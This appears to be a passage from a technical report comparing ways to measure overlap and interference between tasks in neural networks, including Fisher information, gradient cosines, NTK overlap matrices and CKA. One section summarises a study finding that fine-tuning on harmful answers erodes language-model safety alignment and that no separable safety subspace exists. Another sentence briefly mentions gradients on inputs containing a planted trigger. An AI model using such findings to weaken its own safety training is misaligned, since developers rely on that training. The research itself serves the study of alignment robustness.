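Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, attribute much of EWC's poor performance to this effect. They show that in the last layer of an image classifier, the importance EWC assigns to a weight approaches zero as predictions become confident and correct, which leaves the weight unprotected. They fix this by reversing the sign of every output score before computing the importances. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake, so the weights behind it get high values. They report that this substantially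 reduces forgetting. However, the resulting values are no longer the Fisher information, and a score based on them would lose the link to curvature.

Keeping only the diagonal ignores joint effects, and this can make separate tasks look identical. Take a network with two units whose activities are always equal on task A and always opposite on task B. Task A then depends only on the sum of the two output weights, and task B only on their difference. Training on B raises one weight by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so A loses nothing. The scaled Fisher matrices are

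$$\hat F_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat F_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Their product is zero, so the full formula correctly gives an overlap of 0. But both diagonals are (½, ½), so the diagonal formula gives 1.

### Different versions of the Fisher

Many papers that report Fisher information have instead computed the empirical Fisher, which uses the correct answer for each training example in place of answers sampled from the network's own probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher from data, because its answers don't come from the network's distribution. It approaches the true Fisher if the network's probabilities match those in the data, but they argue that this is unlikely in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural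 gradient method* (2014) also describes it as much less useful than the true Fisher for measuring curvature.

This can change the overlap substantially in the four-unit network. The empirical Fisher entry for weight $i$ is the average of $(\hat y - y)^2 h_i^2$, which is zero for every weight once the network fits a task perfectly. If A and B require the same weight on unit 2, joint training fits both, and their empirical overlap is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If they require opposite weights, some error remains, all of it from unit 2. Assuming independent, normally distributed activities, the empirical overlap is then 0.63 instead of 0.36.

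van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions by using them in EWC. Networks learned five two-class image tasks from the CIFAR-10 collection one after another, with 30 runs for each version. The table gives the average accuracy over all the tasks at the end.

| Version | Answers used for each image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
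| Exact | All classes, weighted by the network's probabilities | 84.9 |
| Exact, 500 images per task | The same | 84.6 |
| Sampled | One class, drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.8 |
| Empirical | The correct class | 83.3 |
| Batched empirical | The correct class, with gradients summed over 128 images before squaring | 83.4 |
| No EWC | None | 69.5 |

Every version of the Fisher information helps a lot. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the advantage of the exact version over the empirical one is only suggestive. The differences disappeared on an easier set of digit tasks. The versions differ far more in scale than in performance. The batched version, in which gradients that point in opposite directions cancel before squaring, needed a penalty strength $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Two popular software libraries use the batched version. van de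 Ven recommends the exact computation on fewer examples when computing time is short.

A substitute that takes even less computation comes from Adam, a widely used training algorithm that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used this average in place of the empirical Fisher in six experiments covering five uses, including EWC, removing unneeded weights and merging several models into one. The average performed about as well as the empirical Fisher in all of them, and both beat methods that didn't use Fisher information. For EWC, the average had to be rescaled first. On one set of image tasks, accuracy was 75.3 percent with rescaling and 61.5 percent without.

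Scaling to unit trace removes differences in overall size between versions of the Fisher, but differences in how they distribute importance among the weights still affect the overlap score. The good results in EWC don't show that these differences are harmless, because a penalty can protect enough of the right weights even if their relative importance is quite wrong. Two overlap scores are comparable only if they use Fishers computed in the same way.

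### Predicting transfer with Task2Vec

Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to predict which earlier task would help most with a new one. They took an image network trained on the ImageNet collection and, for each of 1,460 classification tasks, trained a new output layer while keeping the other weights fixed. They then computed the diagonal Fisher information of the fixed weights and averaged it over each filter (a small group of weights that detects one pattern), which gave a list of numbers $F_a$ for each task $a$.

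Their distance between two tasks is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, after an element-by-element division:

$$d_{\text{sym}}(F_a, F_b) = d_{\cos}\left(\frac{F_a}{F_a + F_b}, \frac{F_b}{F_a + F_b}\right)$$

The division makes weak and strong entries count more equally. In the four-unit example, the three active units alone give a cosine similarity of 0.2. Unit 4, which is idle, gives zero divided by zero. Achille and colleagues avoid this with an estimator that in effect adds a small constant to every entry. If the constant is the same for both tasks, the idle unit counts as evenly shared and raises the similarity to 0.33. With 100 idle units instead of one, the similarity would be 0.96. The formula therefore seems a poor choice for two small tasks in a large network, although few filters in a real network are completely idle.

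Tasks about related groups of species tended to lie close together, so the distance matched biological classification well. It predicted transfer less well. Achille and colleagues used the distance to choose an "expert" network for each of 50 species-recognition tasks, from a collection of networks each trained further on one task or a few related ones. Choosing the expert with the smallest distance gave an average error of 44.5 percent, which was better than a random choice (49.8 percent) but worse than always using the general ImageNet network (40.7 percent). The best possible choices would have given 31.2 percent.

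The researchers then added a term for how demanding the expert's own task was:

$$d_{\text{asym}}(a \to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(a, b) - \alpha\, d_{\text{sym}}(a, 0)$$

Here 0 stands for a trivial task that contains no information, and $\alpha$ was 0.15. This version favors experts trained on complex tasks and reduced the error to 34.4 percent. On a second, more varied set of tasks, the original distance did beat the general network, and the added term again improved it. Similarity alone did not predict transfer reliably. It helped to include the complexity of the first task, which is close to the information that scaling to unit trace removes.

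Li and colleagues repeated a test of Task2Vec with language tasks. They trained the language model BERT on 22 datasets and asked which one would best prepare it for another. On average, rankings based on Fisher information placed the best dataset higher than rankings by dataset size did. Size is a strong baseline because larger datasets tend to transfer better. Both tests measure how much learning one task helps with a later one, not how much performance on the first task then declines.

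### Tests on language models

Recent work on language models interprets Fisher overlap in opposite ways. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) treat it as a sign of transfer. They split the weight matrices of RoBERTa, a small language model, into components ordered by size. They then used Kirkpatrick and colleagues' score to measure overlap between the model's original training text and a new task, such as recognizing paraphrases. Overlap was highest for the largest components and declined toward the smallest. Wi and Park infer that training on the new task can reuse the large components but needs to change the small ones.

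Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, treat high overlap as a warning of interference. They wanted to make LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, forget facts about particular people without harming its vision. For each person, they computed Fisher information on questions that require stored facts ("Where does this person live?") and on questions that can be answered from the image ("What color is this person's hair?"). Their score is the plain cosine between the two Fisher diagonals, which would be 0.24 in the four-unit example. Overlap was highest in the parts that process the image and lowest in the language part's MLP layers, which transform each token's activations separately.

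They therefore changed only some of those MLP layers. Correct answers about the targeted people fell from 72 to 46 percent, and those about other people fell from 71 to 64 percent. A standard method that also needs no examples of what to keep did worse on both counts, with 54 and 61 percent. The improvement can't be credited to the overlap score alone, because two other analyses had pointed to the same layers and the new method also trained the model to preserve its answers about clothing, hair and background.

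Both readings of overlap are possible, since shared weights can help or hurt. A test needs some information about where the second task wants to move them. *MixSD* (2026) uses the movement itself. The study trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on new material such as invented facts and measured how much they forgot on five general benchmarks. It also estimated the original model's diagonal empirical Fisher $\hat F$ from 979 benchmark examples. If $\Delta$ is the change in the $n$ weights during the new training, the alignment ratio is

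$$R = \frac{\Delta^{\top} \hat F \Delta \,/\, \|\Delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\hat F)/n}$$

A value of $R$ above 1 means that the change was concentrated in weights the original model was sensitive to. Suppose that learning B in the four-unit network moves weight 3 from 0 to 1. If it also moves weight 2 from 1 to −1, then $R$, calculated with A's true Fisher information, is (1.44/5)/0.25 = 1.15. If weight 2 already suits B and does not change, $R$ is 0. The ratio therefore distinguishes two cases with the same overlap score, 0.36.

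Across about 40 checkpoints for each model size, the correlation between $R$ and forgetting was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, from the smallest model to the largest. $R$ therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in forgetting in the smallest and largest models, and two thirds in the middle one. The squared length of the change, $\|\Delta\|^2$, was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. The checkpoints come from different training methods, which may also have affected forgetting in ways that are correlated with $R$ but not caused by it.

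The weak result for length is at odds with Wi and Park, who argue that forgetting follows from growth in the size of the update. They saw forgetting and update size increase together in RoBERTa, but their theorem multiplies the size of the update by the curvature in the loss's flattest direction. In the four-unit network this curvature is zero for task A, because units 3 and 4 are idle, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any damage however large the update. The same is probably true of most large networks. Forgetting seems to depend on whether the update moves the weights that the first task needs. But computing $R$ requires the weights from before the second task, so someone who has only the finished network can't calculate it.

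## Overlap of gradients

Unlike the alignment ratio, comparing gradients requires only the network's current weights. The gradient of B's loss shows which way further training on B would move those weights. With the network and some examples of both tasks, anyone can compute both gradients and check whether they point in similar directions.

### One step on the other task

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights $w$. A gradient step on B moves the weights by $-\eta g_B$. If the step is small, it changes A's loss by about

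$$L_A(w - \eta g_B) - L_A(w) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two tasks' gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. To a first-order approximation, a gradient step on task B improves task A if the dot product is positive and makes A worse if it is negative, and likewise a step on A at the same learning rate has the same effect on B. Over a whole training run, however, transfer and interference can differ between the two directions.

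In the four-unit network, task A requires +1 on units 1 and 2, and task B requires −1 on unit 2 and +1 on unit 3. With all weights at zero, the gradients are (−0.64, −0.36, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0.36, −0.64, 0) for B. Only unit 2 contributes to their dot product, which is −0.13. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule predicts that a step on B will raise A's loss by 0.0130, and the true rise is 0.0132. If B requires +1 on unit 2 instead, the dot product is +0.13 and A's loss falls by 0.0127.

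Researchers usually divide the dot product by the lengths of the gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

In this example the cosine is −0.24 or +0.24, whereas the Fisher overlap was 0.36 in both cases. But the cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. If B's gradient were a hundredth as long, the cosine would stay the same, but the step would do a hundredth of the damage. In a cosine over all the weights, conflict in some layers can also cancel agreement in others. That could explain how the jointly trained model in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* lost mathematical ability while its gradients stayed nearly perpendicular.

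The rule breaks down just where sequential training begins. Once the network has learned A perfectly, $g_A$ is zero, so the rule predicts that a step on any other task will do no harm. The damage then comes from the next term of the approximation, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B$, where $H_A$ is the curvature of A's loss. In the example, the first step on B moves weight 2 from 1 to 0.928 and raises A's loss from zero to 0.0009. A now has a gradient again, opposed to B's on this weight, and the rule applies from the second step onward. For small steps, the total forgetting is

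$$F \approx -\eta \sum_t g_A(w_t) \cdot g_B(w_t)$$

As the steps get smaller, this sum approaches 0.72, the amount by which learning B after A raises A's loss. If both tasks require +1 on unit 2, learning B never changes that weight, and the sum is zero. Gradients recorded throughout B's training can therefore account for all of the forgetting, but a single measurement at the start may miss it entirely.

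### Exactly opposed gradients

Joint training causes a different problem. Once it has converged with equal weight on the two losses, the combined gradient is zero, so $g_B = -g_A$ and the cosine is −1 unless both gradients are zero.

If A requires a weight of +1 on unit 2 and B requires −1, joint training settles at zero. The gradients on that weight are then −0.36 and +0.36, and each task has a loss of 0.18. If B instead requires 0.99, training settles at 0.995 and each task has a loss of 0.0000045, which is 40,000 times smaller, but the cosine between the gradients is still −1. If both require +1, neither task loses anything and the cosine is undefined. The cosine measured where joint training settles can therefore show that some conflict remains, but not how much.

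The lengths of the gradients do contain that information. If A's loss is quadratic, the loss that A could still remove by training alone is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g_A^{\top} H_A^{-1} g_A$$

which in the example is 0.36²/(2 × 0.36) = 0.18. For small conflicts, one could therefore try to estimate interference from the gradient and the curvature of a single network. In a large network this would probably be unreliable, because many directions have almost no curvature and dividing by a tiny number magnifies any error.

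A measured cosine will rarely be exactly −1, because researchers estimate gradients from samples, which introduces noise. If the noise in each estimate has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, and the two errors are independent, the measured cosine will average about −0.1. Measurements near the end of training may therefore depend more on sample size than on the tasks. With three or more tasks, only the sum of all the gradients has to be zero, so any two can be at any angle.

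Gradients in a trained network can also fail to reveal competition for capacity. Huang and colleagues give an example with one neuron and two tasks whose features, $a$ and $b$, are at right angles. The neuron responds to the direction $\cos\theta\, a + \sin\theta\, b$, so the tasks' losses are $\sin^2\theta$ and $\cos^2\theta$. Their gradients with respect to $\theta$ are $\sin 2\theta$ and $-\sin 2\theta$, which are equal and opposite even though the tasks share no feature. If $a$'s task is more frequent, training drives $\theta$ to zero, where both gradients are zero. The rare task's loss is then at its maximum because the only neuron is used for the other task, but neither gradient reflects this. The same problem could arise when comparing gradients on ordinary inputs with gradients on inputs that contain a planted trigger.

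### Conflict during joint training

Most research on conflicting gradients therefore looks at networks still in training. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. They do not consider conflict harmful in itself, since following the average gradient is the right way to reduce the average loss. They hypothesize that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high. The longer gradient then determines the direction of the step, and the high curvature makes the step help that gradient's task less, and hurt the other task more, than the first-order rule predicts.

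Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part. Whenever $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, it replaces A's gradient with

$$g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

which is perpendicular to B's, and treats B's gradient in the same way. On a benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks, a network trained with PCGrad solved about 70 percent of the tasks, while ordinary joint training solved less than half. On image classification split into 20 tasks, accuracy was 71 percent with PCGrad and 67.7 percent with separate networks. Yu and colleagues also followed two robot tasks in detail. Conflict, unequal lengths and high curvature mostly occurred together until the network began to learn the harder task.

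These results suggest that removing conflict can help training, but they do not test whether a pair of tasks with a more negative cosine interferes more. PCGrad can also stop at a poor solution, because it cancels both gradients completely when they are exactly opposed. In the four-unit network, once weights 1 and 3 are right, the gradients are exactly opposed for every value of weight 2 between −1 and 1. If weight 2 were 0.9, PCGrad would leave it there, with a loss of 0.0018 for A and 0.65 for B. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in real gradients to prevent this. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions whether removing the conflicting part of a gradient is always right, because PCGrad works well only if it makes its corrections in random order.

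Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, come closer to testing a prediction. They train all tasks in one network and regularly try out a step on one task to see what it does to another. The affinity of B for A is

$$Z_{B \to A} = 1 - \frac{L_A(w - \eta g_B)}{L_A(w)} \approx \frac{\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B}{L_A(w)}$$

In the four-unit example, the affinity is −0.026 when the tasks conflict and +0.025 when they agree. Fifty and colleagues average the affinities over training, choose groups of tasks with high affinity and train a new network for each group. On a large collection of indoor scenes, this gave a test loss 10 percent lower than training one network on all the tasks. Their method ran 11.6 times faster than a leading alternative that trains many networks to decide which tasks to group.

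Affinity can still be higher for the worse partner. Suppose that A and two partners, B and C, all use unit 2 equally strongly, and that the best weights are 1 for A, 10 for B and 1 for C. When the weight is zero, a step on B helps A about ten times as much as a step on C. But joint training with B ends at a weight of 5.5, where A's loss is 3.6, while training with C does not raise A's loss at all. Averaging affinity over training corrects part of the error, because steps on B begin to hurt A once the weight passes 1. Fifty and colleagues acknowledge that such counterexamples are easy to construct. They prove that the partner with higher affinity gives more progress on A in a single step, but only for convex losses and under further conditions, such as gradients of equal length.

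*Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) tries to use affinity during training. Tracking the exact value while the network trains is impractical, so the method tracks an approximation that also accounts for changes in each task's own output layer. It then updates groups of tasks one after another.

Removing conflict may also help less than it appears to. Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that large-scale studies by Kurin and colleagues (2022) and Xin and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary joint training matches the specialized methods once researchers tune how much each task counts, and that the reported gains came from poorly tuned comparisons. If so, conflicting gradients were not the main obstacle, and PCGrad's success is weak evidence that the cosine predicts interference. The objection applies less directly to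 Fifty and colleagues, whose method changes which tasks share a network.

Sadrieh's measurements show that the amount of conflict found depends heavily on how conflict is defined. The thesis compares gradients from different phrasings of the same instructions. Their cosines were consistently positive, yet for 57 percent of the trained weights at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs. This is possible because the cosine depends mostly on the weights with large gradients. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite signs in one of their two entries but a cosine of 0.98. If the signs were random, they would disagree for 50 percent of the weights with two phrasings and 94 percent with five, so the phrasings may have agreed more than the 57 percent suggests.

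### Subspaces and chance

A task has a different gradient for every input, and a single average gradient can hide most of them. One can instead take the $k$ directions that account for most of A's gradients and the $k$ directions that account for most of B's. Write them as the columns of two matrices, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, with all columns of a matrix at right angles and of length 1. The singular values of $Q_A^{\top} Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. A common overlap score is the average squared cosine:

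$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\left\|Q_A^{\top} Q_B\right\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces in $d$ dimensions, the expected overlap is $k/d$, because each column of $Q_A$ is a random direction and has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length inside the other subspace. For 64 of 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.6 percent.

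In the four-unit network, A's gradients span units 1 and 2, and B's span units 2 and 3. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the overlap is 0.5, which is also the expected overlap between two random two-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space. The score is the same whether the tasks require equal or opposite weights on unit 2, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its negative.

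The overlap expected by chance depends on which score is used. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest of the 64 principal-angle cosines is typically about 0.25, and the average squared cosine is 0.016. The cosine between two random $d$-dimensional vectors averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.001 for a million weights.

These formulas assume that every direction is equally likely, which is not true of real gradients. If the gradients of almost all tasks lay within the same 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, two otherwise random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 16 percent. An overlap of 10 percent would then be well above the formula's chance level but would not be evidence that the two tasks are related. The overlap between unrelated tasks in the same network is probably a better baseline.

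### The neural-tangent-kernel overlap matrix

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, connect principal angles to forgetting. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. In such networks the weights move so little during training that the output is almost linear in them:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \phi(x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

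Here $f_0$ and $w_0$ are the initial output and weights, and $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output. Unlike the gradient of the loss, it does not vanish when the network fits a task perfectly. In the four-unit network, $\phi(x)$ is the list of activities, $h_1$ to $h_4$.

Stack these gradients for all of a task's inputs into a matrix and decompose it as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are the directions in weight space to which the task's outputs are sensitive, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. The overlap matrix is

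$$O = V_A^{\top} V_B$$

and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks. With squared error, the columns of $V$ are also the principal directions of the full Fisher matrix. In the earlier example where A depends on the sum of two weights and B on their difference, $O$ is therefore zero, as it should be, while the diagonal Fisher overlap was 1.

Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared change in the outputs on A's inputs, added up over the inputs, and show that for ordinary training it is

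$$\Delta = \left\|U_A \Sigma_A\, O\, M_B\, \tilde y_B\right\|^2$$

The vector $\tilde y_B$ is what remains for the network to learn on B after it has learned A, and $M_B$ converts this into movement along B's directions. The formula leads to a simpler upper bound:

$$\Delta \le \sigma_A^2 \,\cos^2\theta_1\, \|M_B\, \tilde y_B\|^2$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the largest strength in $\Sigma_A$ and $\theta_1$ is the smallest principal angle. Closer alignment allows more forgetting, but only if the network still has something to learn. Very similar tasks tend to leave little to learn, so forgetting can be greatest at intermediate similarity.

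The exact formula distinguishes the two versions of the example, the bound distinguishes them poorly, and the matrix $O$ is the same in both. When B requires −1 on unit 2, the average squared change in A's output is 1.44, and the bound is 3.2. The change is twice the forgetting of 0.72 because the loss is half the squared error. When B requires +1, A's output does not change, but the bound is still 0.64 because the network has to move weight 3 and the bound ignores the direction of the movement.

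To test the theory, Doan and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Accuracy on the first task fell less when the largest singular value of the overlap matrix between the first and last tasks was smaller. They seem to have compared training methods that protect earlier tasks to different degrees, not pairs of tasks that differ in similarity. The result therefore supports the claim that reducing the overlap reduces forgetting, but it does not show that the matrix can rank pairs of tasks by how much they will interfere.

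OGD stores output gradients from earlier tasks and removes their directions from later updates. PCA-OGD, the proposed method, stores the principal directions of the gradients instead. A-GEM uses gradients of the loss on stored examples and recomputes those gradients during training. The table gives forgetting in percentage points of accuracy for the rotated digits and for Split CIFAR, a sequence of tasks with photographs.

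| Method | Rotated digits | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| EWC | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| A-GEM | 9.9 | 31.4 |
| OGD | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| PCA-OGD | 11.7 | 5.4 |

The theory assumes that output gradients do not change during training. They stopped changing after one task on Split CIFAR, where PCA-OGD did best, but kept changing on the rotated digits. The stored directions therefore went out of date on the digits, and A-GEM did best. A-GEM's failure on Split CIFAR may be related to the vanishing loss gradient. Doan and colleagues point out that, in a close relative of the method, tasks the network has learned well contribute little to the protection.

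### Evidence from language models

Huang and colleagues measured gradient interference in language models training on ordinary text. Every 100 steps, they inserted 100 examples of an artificial task, comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. They computed a reference direction from the task's gradient over all 10,000 possible examples, then measured its cosine with the gradient from the ordinary text. They used only the neurons with the largest gradients in the first layer's MLP, where the models seemed to solve the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in one with a billion. Between insertions, the larger models also retained more of what they had learned.

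Huang and colleagues conclude that the larger model has little or no interference on these neurons. They count any departure from zero as interference and attribute the smaller model's value to random collisions. But a positive cosine should mean that steps on ordinary text help the task. Chance would also produce some of the decline in spread. A neuron in this layer receives 192 inputs in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one. If the researchers used the same number of neurons in each, random cosines would be about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model. The measured spread was 4.5 times as large.

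Their theory also gives a reason to measure the length of gradients as well as the angle between them. In the simplified regression model, the length of the common tasks' gradient is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \delta}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the strength of their most important feature and $\delta$ is the part of these tasks that the shared layer has not yet captured. A wide layer can capture nearly everything, which makes $\delta$ small. The common tasks then barely change the weights, so the network can keep what it has learned about rare tasks. The cosine cannot detect this effect because it ignores length.

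In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether safe behavior has its own directions in weight space. They compared weight updates, each the sum of many gradient steps, in five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The alignment update is the difference in weights between a base model and the version its developers trained to be helpful and harmless. They then trained the aligned models further on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers.

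The strongest $k$ alignment directions contained about the same share of each new update as $k$ random directions did, and this share grew in proportion to $k$. By this measure, both updates overlapped with alignment no more than chance predicts. However, the effect of a change depended on which directions it used, even when the overlap score was the same. The part of the mathematics update within the alignment directions improved mathematics more than an equally large part in random directions, and the corresponding part of the harmful update made the model more harmful.

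The researchers also trained on a mixture with 20 percent harmful examples. In the smallest Qwen model, this raised mathematics accuracy from 47 to 60 percent and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update within the stronger half of the alignment directions gave 55 percent and 1.80, which preserved about three-fifths of the gain in accuracy and two-fifths of the rise in harmfulness. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept about a seventh of the gain in accuracy but nearly half of the rise in harmfulness. Removing the alignment directions instead did not selectively reduce harmfulness in any of the models.

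Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other, using the average squared cosine and its chance level. All pairs overlapped more than chance, and the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, since both change how safe the model is and a subspace includes opposite directions. The harmful and mathematics updates may overlap most partly because they start from the same model and come from similar training. In models trained only for safety, however, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and safety updates, which do not share a starting point.

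The study also found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace captures safety separately from general learning. They chose the directions that account for the most of an update or a set of activations, so the comparison could have missed a behavior that relies on a few weak directions.

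## Centered kernel alignment and canonical correlation

Fisher information and gradients describe a task by the weights it depends on. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and a family of scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead compare the activations those weights produce, measuring how alike two representations are. They require only a layer's activations on a set of inputs, not gradients or labels.

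### From activations to a score

The table $X$ holds a layer's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted. $Y$ is the same kind of table for another layer or another network. Comparing the tables column by column makes little sense, because unit 5 in one network has no particular connection to unit 5 in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing how the two layers arrange the inputs relative to one another.

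The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $XX^{\top}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. CKA is the cosine between $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. This simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The score is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. Other versions replace linear CKA's dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, such as the RBF kernel, which gives more weight to close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues found that these versions mostly gave results similar to those of linear CKA. In this report, "CKA" means the linear version.

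A second way to write the formula shows what the score depends on. Split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of activity in order of variance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$'s component $i$, $\mu_j$ the variance of $Y$'s component $j$, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two over the inputs. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

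CCA leaves out the variances. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s units and the weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the narrower layer has $p$ units, there are $p$ correlations $\rho_i$, and a common summary is

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2$$

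This is the same average squared cosine that measures the overlap of gradient subspaces, applied to patterns over inputs instead of directions in weight space.

Two variants are meant to make CCA less sensitive to components with very little variance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each layer to its largest components, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99 percent. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all components but averages the correlations with more weight on those that account for more of one layer's activity.

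The Procrustes distance does not use correlations. It rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, scale both tables to length 1 first, so that the squared distance lies between 0 and 2:

$$d^2 = \min_{R^{\top}R = I} \|Y - XR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

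The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$.

The scores differ in which changes to a representation leave them unchanged:

| Score | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| SVCCA | No effect | No effect | No effect if the retained components span the same space |
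| PWCCA | Can change the score | No effect | Can change the score |
| Procrustes | No effect | No effect, after normalization | Changes the score |

A similarity score should arguably ignore every invertible linear map of a layer's activations, since the next layer could undo the map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues object that these maps still affect training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activations vary most. They also prove that a score with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, CCA would typically rate any two layers as identical.

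### The same inputs for both representations

Row $i$ of both tables must come from the same input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, includes this condition in the definition. These scores therefore cannot directly compare two tasks with different inputs. For example, if one task is to translate French and the other is to write code, no French sentence corresponds to a particular program, so any pairing of the rows would be arbitrary. The principal angles that Ponkshe and colleagues computed between sets of activations avoid this problem because they compare directions among a layer's units.

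One workable design takes a fixed set of inputs and records a layer's activations before and after the network learns the second task, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) does with CKA. The result depends on the layer. In the four-unit network only the output weights learn, so the hidden activations on A's inputs are the same before and after training on B. All the scores for that layer indicate identical representations, even if A's loss has risen by 0.72. The output does change, from $h_1 + h_2$ to $h_1 - h_2$. For a single output, CKA is the squared correlation, which here is (0.64 − 0.36)² ≈ 0.08.

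Another design trains a separate network on each task and runs both on shared inputs. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar images in 100 classes. Their early layers were similar to each other on test images from either dataset, and much less similar to those of untrained networks. Because each network learns only one task, this comparison might overestimate or underestimate how much the tasks overlap in a network that learns both.

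Comparing separate networks also requires a baseline, since two networks that learned the same task differ too. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculate by how much in a simple case. Two linear networks with one hidden layer learn the same rule from independent noisy samples. If $s$ is the ratio of signal to noise and there are $\alpha > 1$ examples per input dimension, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

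$$\rho = \frac{s}{s + 1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

With $s = 1$, this is 0.91 for 11 examples per dimension, 0.5 for 2 and 0.09 for 1.1. Nonlinear networks behaved similarly in their experiments, which used a score based on nearest neighbors instead of CKA. So a low score between networks trained on tasks A and B may reflect too little data or too much noise. Architecture also affects the score. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that both SVCCA and CKA grouped networks trained on the same task by architecture.

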